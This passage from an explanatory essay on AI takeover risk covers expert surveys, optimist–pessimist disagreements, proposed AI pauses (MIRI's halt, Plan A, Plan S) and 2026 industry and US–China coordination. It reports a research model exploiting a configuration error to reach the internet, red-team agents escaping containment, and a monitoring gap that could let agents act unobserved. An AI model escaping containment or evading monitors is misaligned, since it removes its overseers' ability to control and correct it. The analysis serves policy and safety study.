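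The wording of a question can also change the answers greatly. Respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when people could automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, so different beliefs about technology can't easily explain the 56-year gap. If wording matters this much for a date, it may matter as much for the probability of a catastrophe that few respondents have studied.

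In a newer and much smaller survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) says that all of them had written or contributed to papers on AI, some of which were not peer-reviewed, and it gives no response rate. Asked whether an AI capable of improving itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4 percent found this very plausible and 33.3 percent somewhat plausible. A respondent who put the risk at 5 percent could reasonably call it "plausible", so these figures don't show how probable the researchers thought it was.

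Cybernews also asked about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century, and more than four in ten respondents put it at 10 percent or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. This result cannot show whether opinion has changed since the AI Impacts survey, because a catastrophe could fall far short of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and people could cause one by using AI.

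Only 20.4 percent of respondents named misaligned AI as the greatest danger of the next ten years, while 37.9 percent chose misuse by people and 28.2 percent chose effects on society such as the concentration of power. Even if the 103 respondents had been a random sample, the figure for misalignment would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Respondents who chose misuse may also consider misalignment a serious danger.

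Panels of forecasters have usually given lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists spent months debating several threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI specialist put it at 3 percent. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2 and 12 percent. Neither question covers a takeover that kills fewer than a tenth of humanity.

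Selection affects all of these groups. A reader commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* pointed out that people who think human-level AI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders, so a survey of those leaders will overstate how common worry is among experts generally. People who think AI is safe may be more likely to become AI researchers.

It is also unclear who the experts are. Machine learning researchers know more than most people about whether someone will soon build a superintelligence, but they have no special knowledge of how an army would respond to a cyberattack or how a government would treat an AI's offer of help. Both would affect how easy a takeover would be.

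### Where optimists and pessimists part

*Why They Disagree* traces such differences to the reasoning behind them. Its three authors used AI models to extract arguments about AI from the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. They found 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, and compared the arguments for each conclusion with those for opposing ones. They looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers resolved all their others.

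| Kind of claim | Share of all claims | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists therefore mostly agree about present AI and about what would be bad, but disagree about what will happen and why. For *Why They Disagree*, two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them. AI models also judged whether two speakers contradicted each other about a cause or a forecast, which is a harder task. The guests on one podcast are also an odd sample of experts.

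LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagree about how superintelligence would develop and whether people could control it. LeCun expects it to emerge gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. He thinks breakthroughs will spread through the industry too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and that each person's AI assistant will block manipulative messages the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and modifying themselves. He compares controlling them permanently to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

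The experts' most informative disagreement is over whether people could recover from a failure to control AI. Suppose control had a 1 percent chance of failing each year. The chance of at least one failure over a century would be about 63 percent. If the first failure is final, as Yampolskiy believes, that is also the chance that humanity never recovers. If well-behaved AIs can contain a failure while people repair the damage, as LeCun believes, it is the chance of serious but repairable damage. Buterin and Kokotajlo's disagreement over who would control the second-strongest AI was also about whether people could recover.

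The most common optimistic argument in the podcasts, which ten speakers made, was that no credible path to superintelligence exists in the near term. These speakers reject the Creation link. Another group argued that AI would lack the drives that might lead it to harm people, because it is engineered rather than evolved. Neither argument implies that humanity could resist a misaligned superintelligence if one appeared. LeCun's points about assistants and the spread of breakthroughs are relevant to that question, but they depend on there being many AIs of similar strength.

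### What the estimates are worth

Nobody can check estimates of takeover risk by counting outcomes, because a permanent takeover would happen at most once. People can check a weather forecaster this way, for example by counting how often it rained on days given a 30 percent chance of rain.

A few years without a takeover would also provide little evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 15 percent chance of takeover within three years and another gives 1 percent. If no takeover happens, the first had given that outcome an 85 percent chance and the second 99 percent, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the second by only 54 to 46. The forecasts may also change the outcome. If Christiano's warning persuades governments to act and no takeover follows, he may still have been right.

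Forecasters can at least be tested on nearer events. The specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also predicted AI progress, and both groups underestimated it. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. But in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between the accuracy of participants' short-term forecasts and how worried they were about extinction.

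*Why They Disagree* cites an earlier project in which small groups of opposing experts discussed AI risk for months and still disagreed almost as much as when they started. They too disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, so new evidence might change their minds even though discussion barely did.

A breakdown like Carlsmith's lets readers tie that evidence to a specific premise. If AISI repeated its Zero Energy test with a live security team and the models still won every time, the result would bear on his fifth premise and hardly at all on his third. Someone who gives only a total of 10 percent could respond to the same result by moving to 12 or to 30, and nobody could tell which move was wrong. Forecasters could also predict the result before AISI ran the test. AISI made such a prediction for the original range, wrongly expecting that no model released in 2026 would succeed. That error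 was about what AI can do, so it doesn't show whether AISI would also misjudge what an AI will try to do or how well people would respond.

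## Pausing AI, and the plans left if a pause fails

If defenders cannot fix the world's vulnerabilities before a misaligned superintelligence arrives, they can still try to delay it. People who expect an easy takeover therefore tend to prioritize a *pause*, a deliberate, coordinated halt or slowdown in developing more capable AI. A pause could succeed even if most of the world's computers stayed insecure.

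In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain why their team at MIRI does not rely on defence. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper to use than to stop. In computer security, defenders might win eventually, but AI may attack vital systems before anyone has secured them all. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has thought of. Scher and colleagues consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

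That is plausible if there are many such technologies. If there are ten, and the chance of finding a defence against each is 90 percent, the chance of defending against all ten is only 35 percent. But an attack could do terrible damage without giving the attacker lasting control, so this is a better argument for expecting catastrophes than disempowerment.

### MIRI's proposed halt

If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If America and China both stopped but left everyone else free, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose a coalition, led by the two powers, that would offer other states security and access to AI if they joined and could impose sanctions if they refused. It would limit the computation that anyone could use to train a model:

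| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones like them. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the compute used in a training run was 500 times the limit. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for its low cost, used about four times the limit.

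Inspectors could enforce this because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. The coalition would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. A group with 16 H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

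Counting chips would not be enough for long, because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model trained at the limit would match the largest run of 2025 in less than six years. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, it would take less than three years. One invention can also save years of work. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

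The coalition would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for investigators to interview. The ban looks like the hardest part of the halt to verify, because an algorithm can be written in a notebook and is easier to hide than thousands of chips, which need a building and a power supply.

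The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems. Scher and colleagues chose to leave existing chips in use, so a country that quit the agreement could start a large training run fairly soon. If the coalition scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but fewer governments would agree to that. Scher and colleagues believed their version would work technically if governments adopted it at once, though they acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

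### Plan A and Plan S

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a milder course called Plan A. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China make a deal that delays it until 2040. AI keeps improving and surpasses top human experts after about five years. The two countries then hold it at that level until they are very confident they can align something stronger.

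In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo described four principles behind the plan. The deal should buy time. AI companies should publish how they train their models, so that outsiders can see unsafe practices. Other companies and countries should be able to catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly. If the deal collapses, governments should be able to undo the progress by destroying the data centres built since it was made.

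Kokotajlo thinks governments could verify such a deal because about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips would fall behind the open ones.

Even with this slowdown, change would be faster than in any period in history. In the story, the economy comes close to doubling every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Under Plan A, people would therefore still depend on AI in much of the way that MIRI's essay on the handover warns about, though with more openness and competition. One critic expects the plan to leave humanity permanently disempowered even if it prevents extinction.

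Plan A's developers estimated a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments would adopt it or something like it. Even if governments adopt Plan A, Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but considers every alternative worse.

The main alternative in the same family is Plan S, which thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists as "Shut It All Down". The version that Eli Lifland, one of Plan A's developers, likes best would stop AI progress for at least three to five years and then resume it much more slowly than Plan A would.

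Lifland prefers Plan A because he isn't confident that a deal would last. He estimates a 35 to 40 percent chance, with a wide margin of error, that it would dissolve or lose much of its effect within five years. If a deal collapsed after three years, researchers would have gained the same time under either plan, but under Plan A they would have had much more help with safety work from better AIs.

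A risk of 37.5 percent over five years is about 9 percent a year. If the annual risk stayed at that level, a deal would have about a 39 percent chance of lasting the ten years in Plan A's story, and about a 10 percent chance of lasting 25 years. The annual risk might fall once inspections became routine, or rise as superintelligence became easier to build. Lifland guesses that a deal would be less stable under Plan S, because there wouldn't be better AIs that could help develop ways of verifying it, but he is not confident.

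He also sees an advantage in Plan S, because a full stop is simple, whereas under Plan A regulators could misjudge a system and let progress continue too fast. He thinks Plan S might be the better choice if deals rarely collapsed. He would still want people to build superintelligence eventually, probably within 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects would remain dangerous in the meantime.

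Supporters of Plan S emphasize its simplicity. One argues that "don't train new AI" is a rule people can follow, while nobody yet knows how to write regulations that tell a good safety case from a bad one. The same supporter points out that countries have held back from human cloning for decades. The comparison is imperfect, though, because giving up cloning did not make a country fall behind in military or economic power.

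Others doubt that AIs would be much help with alignment. Soares expects people who work on it with AIs to converge on wrong answers, and thinks they should probably stop. But he thinks trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. Lifland's argument works only if AIs that are still safe are good enough at safety research to justify the added risk. Recent models' success at mathematics and hacking is only indirect evidence of that, because a computer can check a proof or an intrusion much more easily than whether an AI is aligned.

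### How a slowdown could make takeoff faster

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder" for everything that builds up during a pause and would speed up AI progress if the pause ended.

Plan A holds back software from about 2030, but countries keep building data centres. The world has about 100 times as much computing power by 2033, and 100 times more again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If it would have taken a year in 2030, it would take much less time after a breakdown:

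| When the deal breaks down | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours |

The result depends heavily on the figure of five. If a tenfold increase in chips only doubled the speed, the explosion would take about three months in 2033 and three weeks in 2040. The 14-hour estimate also leaves out the time training runs take.

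Unused algorithms would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies publish their research, and an international body decides which methods are too dangerous to use. A company or country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods almost at once. Forethought thinks a secret project might then reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive strategic advantage. A government that feared this would be tempted to break the deal first.

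More and more projects could do this as chips spread during the 2030s. If five projects each had a 1 percent chance of defecting in a given year, the chance that at least one defected would be about 5 percent. With 50 projects, it would be about 40 percent.

Plan A proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would put almost all of its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada, where the other side could easily destroy them. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If China caught the United States cheating, it would stop sending the messages and bomb the data centres.

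To deter cheating, each side would have to notice a violation, be willing to act on it, and act in time. Forethought doubts all three. If an intelligence explosion took two weeks, inspectors who needed five days to detect it would find it about a third of the way through. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to begin containing its own agents on its own computers. The cheating country could also send troops to defend its data centres, copy its new model elsewhere before they were bombed, or secretly disable the mechanism that switches off the chips.

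Forethought worries most that governments would be unwilling to punish cheating under Plan A. Fear of retaliation discourages countries from attacking in a nuclear standoff, and under Plan A it would also discourage a government from punishing a cheat, since the other side would destroy its data centres in return. To prevent a quick recovery, both sides would also have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

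Retaliation could even leave the victim further behind. In Plan A's story, America has 35 percent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20 percent. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, and America has ten times as many of these as China. If China punished American cheating, it would go from having more than half as much computing power as America to a tenth as much. To retaliate, China would have to fear a misaligned superintelligence more than it feared losing to America.

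Forethought suggests handing the decision to reliable AI systems that would bomb data centres automatically when they detected a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but it would also give AI control of weapons, and people would have to be sure that those systems were aligned. It would also contradict an agreement between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that they agreed in November 2026 that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously.

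Forethought's other proposal is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. This would leave much less computing power available for a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and governments could still allow more chips later if that proved safer. Reversing a build-up of chips would mean persuading countries to destroy expensive data centres. The drawback is that large models that reason in readable text are easier to supervise than small, efficient ones that reason in a form people cannot read. Software is also easier to steal than a data centre. Forethought leans towards starting with software but is unsure which approach is safer, and remains sympathetic to Plan A.

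### An AI too small to police

Byrnes's new kind of AI would also undermine these deals, because it might need so few chips that inspectors would never find them. At his estimate of 2 × 10²² FLOP, training it would require approval under MIRI's halt. But a group could legally keep 16 H100s without monitoring, and those could finish the training in about two weeks. To close this gap, the coalition would have to monitor ordinary gaming computers, which Scher and colleagues say might be impossible and would be morally undesirable. They concede that their agreement would not withstand a successful new kind of AI that needed much less computation.

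In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter citing Byrnes concluded that governments should restrict the publication of advanced AI research, as the United States has long restricted research on military radar and nuclear weapons. Plan A does nearly the opposite by making research public. One of its developers replied that secrecy would make AI risks harder for the public to judge, but was open to restrictions if there was enough political will and a way to limit the harm. Another commenter said that if American and Chinese officials both knew how to build a superintelligence on a few chips, each government could build one without the other noticing.

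Defenders of Plan A answer that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms has depended on large amounts of computing power. That is reassuring about language models, but it is weak evidence that a method nobody has found yet would also need that much computing power.

Someone who mainly fears a buildup of chips would restrict chips and let research continue, while someone who agrees with Byrnes would restrict research and worry less about chips. MIRI's proposed halt would restrict both research and large training runs, but it can work only as well as its inspections for banned research, which are its weakest.

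### Plans that need less political will

Before Plan A appeared, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranked five plans by how much support they would need. The AI Futures Project later used some of the same letters for similar plans.

| Plan | Political will | Time gained | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | 10 years | The agreement may never happen, or may collapse |
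| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | Rivals keep working and may retaliate |
| C | The leading AI company spends its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | The work is hurried and later systems may inherit its mistakes |
| D | A small team inside the company cares | Little | The team has few chips and cannot stop the company |
| E | Almost nobody makes an effort | None | There is no safety plan to carry out |

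Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. He still thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, where employees and leaders of AI companies can make a difference without waiting for a treaty.

Under Plan C, a company would use its lead to make its AI safe enough to take over the remaining safety research. Kokotajlo finds it absurd to expect people to solve alignment in three months. He thinks even a decade would probably not be enough if humans did all the research, but a billion aligned AIs working at 100 times human speed might manage it in a few years. The company would have to align the first of those AIs before they could help. Plan B gives people more time, but the AI Futures Project's version involves sabotaging Chinese projects, which could start a war or convince China to race harder.

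A lead could also allow a *pivotal act*, a single action that permanently removes the danger. Yudkowsky used his best-known example, an AI that destroys all the world's graphics chips, to show how drastic such an act might have to be. In the usual proposal, the first aligned superintelligence would stop anyone else from building a misaligned one.

A pivotal act relies on the same premise as an easy takeover, that one AI could overpower the world. If so, an aligned AI could do it too, and then prevent others from trying. If the world is hard to overpower, a pivotal act would be hard too, but less necessary.

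Getting there would be difficult because the developer would have to align an extremely powerful AI on the first attempt, within a few months, and then use it against countries that had not agreed. A nuclear state that learned of the plan might attack before it could succeed. If the act worked, the rest of the world would have to trust both the machine and its owners, as in the rescue that Byrnes considers.

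*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* describes a hopeful scenario in which aligned AIs come to heavily outnumber misaligned ones and hold them in check, so nobody would need to seize control. But several companies would have to succeed at alignment, and their AIs would have to be strong enough to do this before a misaligned AI took the lead.

Governments can also strengthen the world's defences without any agreement. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes speeding up work on technologies that would help society withstand and recover from disruption by AI. Better air filters and more secure software, two of the measures Buterin favours, would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. They would also make a pause more valuable, because defenders could use the extra time to put them in place.

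But hardening is slow. While testing its own security in 2026, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a program that compresses data for much of the web. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing it was dangerous, but had not released a new version, so ordinary users could not install the fix for months.

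### Could a pause be worse than no pause?

These fallbacks are worse than a pause only if a pause would reduce the risk enough to justify its downsides. Many people deny that it would. The writer Timothy B. Lee finds *AI 2040* implausible because he does not believe that superintelligence implies near-omnipotence, so he rejects the Openings link. If he is right, a pause would sacrifice a great deal to prevent an unlikely disaster. thezvi agrees that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away should oppose Plan A.

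The losses from a pause could include lives. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, and a pause would reduce the chance of human extinction from 10 to 5 percent. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 400 million lives on average, which is more than would be lost to the delay if the pause lasted less than about 13 years. If the pause reduced the risk by only one percentage point, it would have to last less than three years. This comparison leaves out future generations, who would strengthen the case for a pause, and any other harms a delay might cause.

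Some critics fear the power a pause would give governments. To enforce MIRI's halt, officials would track chips, monitor training and watch researchers, and an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and shared control between countries. Whether those would be enough depends on how long the halt lasted, since governments tend to keep emergency powers after the emergency ends.

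Others worry about who would win if a pause ended. Plan A lets China approach America in both chips and algorithms. Forethought thinks China's industrial strength could well put it on top after a breakdown, and fears a single global dictator. It still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington would be least likely to accept the concessions that would attract China. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspectors could check whether both sides were obeying such a deal, but the two governments would still have to agree on how to divide power.

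Dry tinder is the strongest reason to think that a pause could increase the risk of takeover itself. Suppose a deal that held would leave a 5 percent risk, and that the deal had a 40 percent chance of collapsing into a race with a risk of *b*. The total would be

0.6 × 5% + 0.4*b* = 3% + 0.4*b*

Even if a race after the collapse were certain to end in takeover, the total would be 43 percent. So someone who puts the risk without a deal at 50 percent should still want one, while someone who puts it at 10 percent should oppose the deal if *b* is above 17.5 percent. Forethought makes the same point with an extreme case. If an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to cause extinction, making it 100 times faster can hardly make things worse, but extra chips could do great harm if the explosion would not have happened without them.

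Pessimists about takeover therefore have good reason to prefer even a fragile pause to the fallbacks. For optimists, the choice depends on how the pause is designed. A pause that let chips accumulate could be worse than none. Restricting both chips and research would sacrifice more of AI's benefits, but if the pause failed, developers would have fewer chips and less research to race with.

### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

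AI companies stopped some of their work several times in 2026. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August, after the Hugging Face attack, and moved resources into safety. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

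OpenAI used the second pause to test its security by having teams of agents try to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and said no easy route to the internet would have let the agents hide their actions from its monitors. Outsiders could not confirm all of this. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every such weakness in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

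On 30 November, without a new incident to prompt him, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving models to making them safer, and that more than 100 other employees were following. The company also fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws. Smaller research projects continued, so the company would make up some of the delay. Amodei said it would wait longer if its security was not good enough by January.

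Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after it had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. This suggests that a company will sometimes accept a short delay even when investors are watching. But these pauses added little time. METR's time horizon had been doubling every 89 days, and at that rate it grows about 40 percent in six weeks and about 9 percent in 11 days. The ten-year delay in Plan A's story is almost 90 times as long as Anthropic's.

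The companies also chose when to stop and restart, and their rivals did not have to join them. The pauses show that a short stop can lead to useful repairs, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a long one would last while competitors were gaining ground.

### Coordination in December 2026

Many people inside the industry want something stronger. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span on 12 September. At the end of the month, several companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

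Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a column from Axios, reports that by early December this had produced no new laws or real enforcement. Amodei now wants Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would prove their safeguards before passing each limit.

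Amodei's waiting period would matter most in a fast takeoff. If a new generation of models took six months to develop, a 90-day wait would lengthen each cycle by half. If AIs cut development to two weeks, the same wait would reduce the number of generations from 26 a year to three or four. But the requirement would apply only to companies under American law, and a developer might avoid it by calling a new generation an update.

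David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", because small companies, unlike large ones, cannot afford to comply with such rules. His objection applies less to a rule that covers only the largest training runs, which small companies cannot afford anyway. Safety advocates reply that smaller models can be dangerous too, particularly if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

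After a meeting on 3 December, the government said that the companies that signed the White House accord would hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also committed to minimum standards of internal control by 31 January 2027 and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These measures could help catch incidents like the one in July, but they do not limit how capable a model may become.

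The United States and China, whose participation any lasting pause would need, agreed in September to hold regular discussions about AI and to set up a direct channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, though the American one uses the term "super intelligence" in place of "AI". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

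An incident channel could keep a government from mistaking an escaped AI's attack for a deliberate one by its rival. It would work only if the country the AI came from knew what had happened, and OpenAI was slow to discover that in July. The channel would not reveal a secret training run. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends using the talks to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. Both MIRI's halt and Plan A would require such verification.

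When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. They promised more cooperation but announced no limits on training, and they were still arguing over American restrictions on advanced chip sales. Those restrictions might give the United States something to offer in a deal, but they also give China a reason to build a supply of chips that American inspectors could not trace. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
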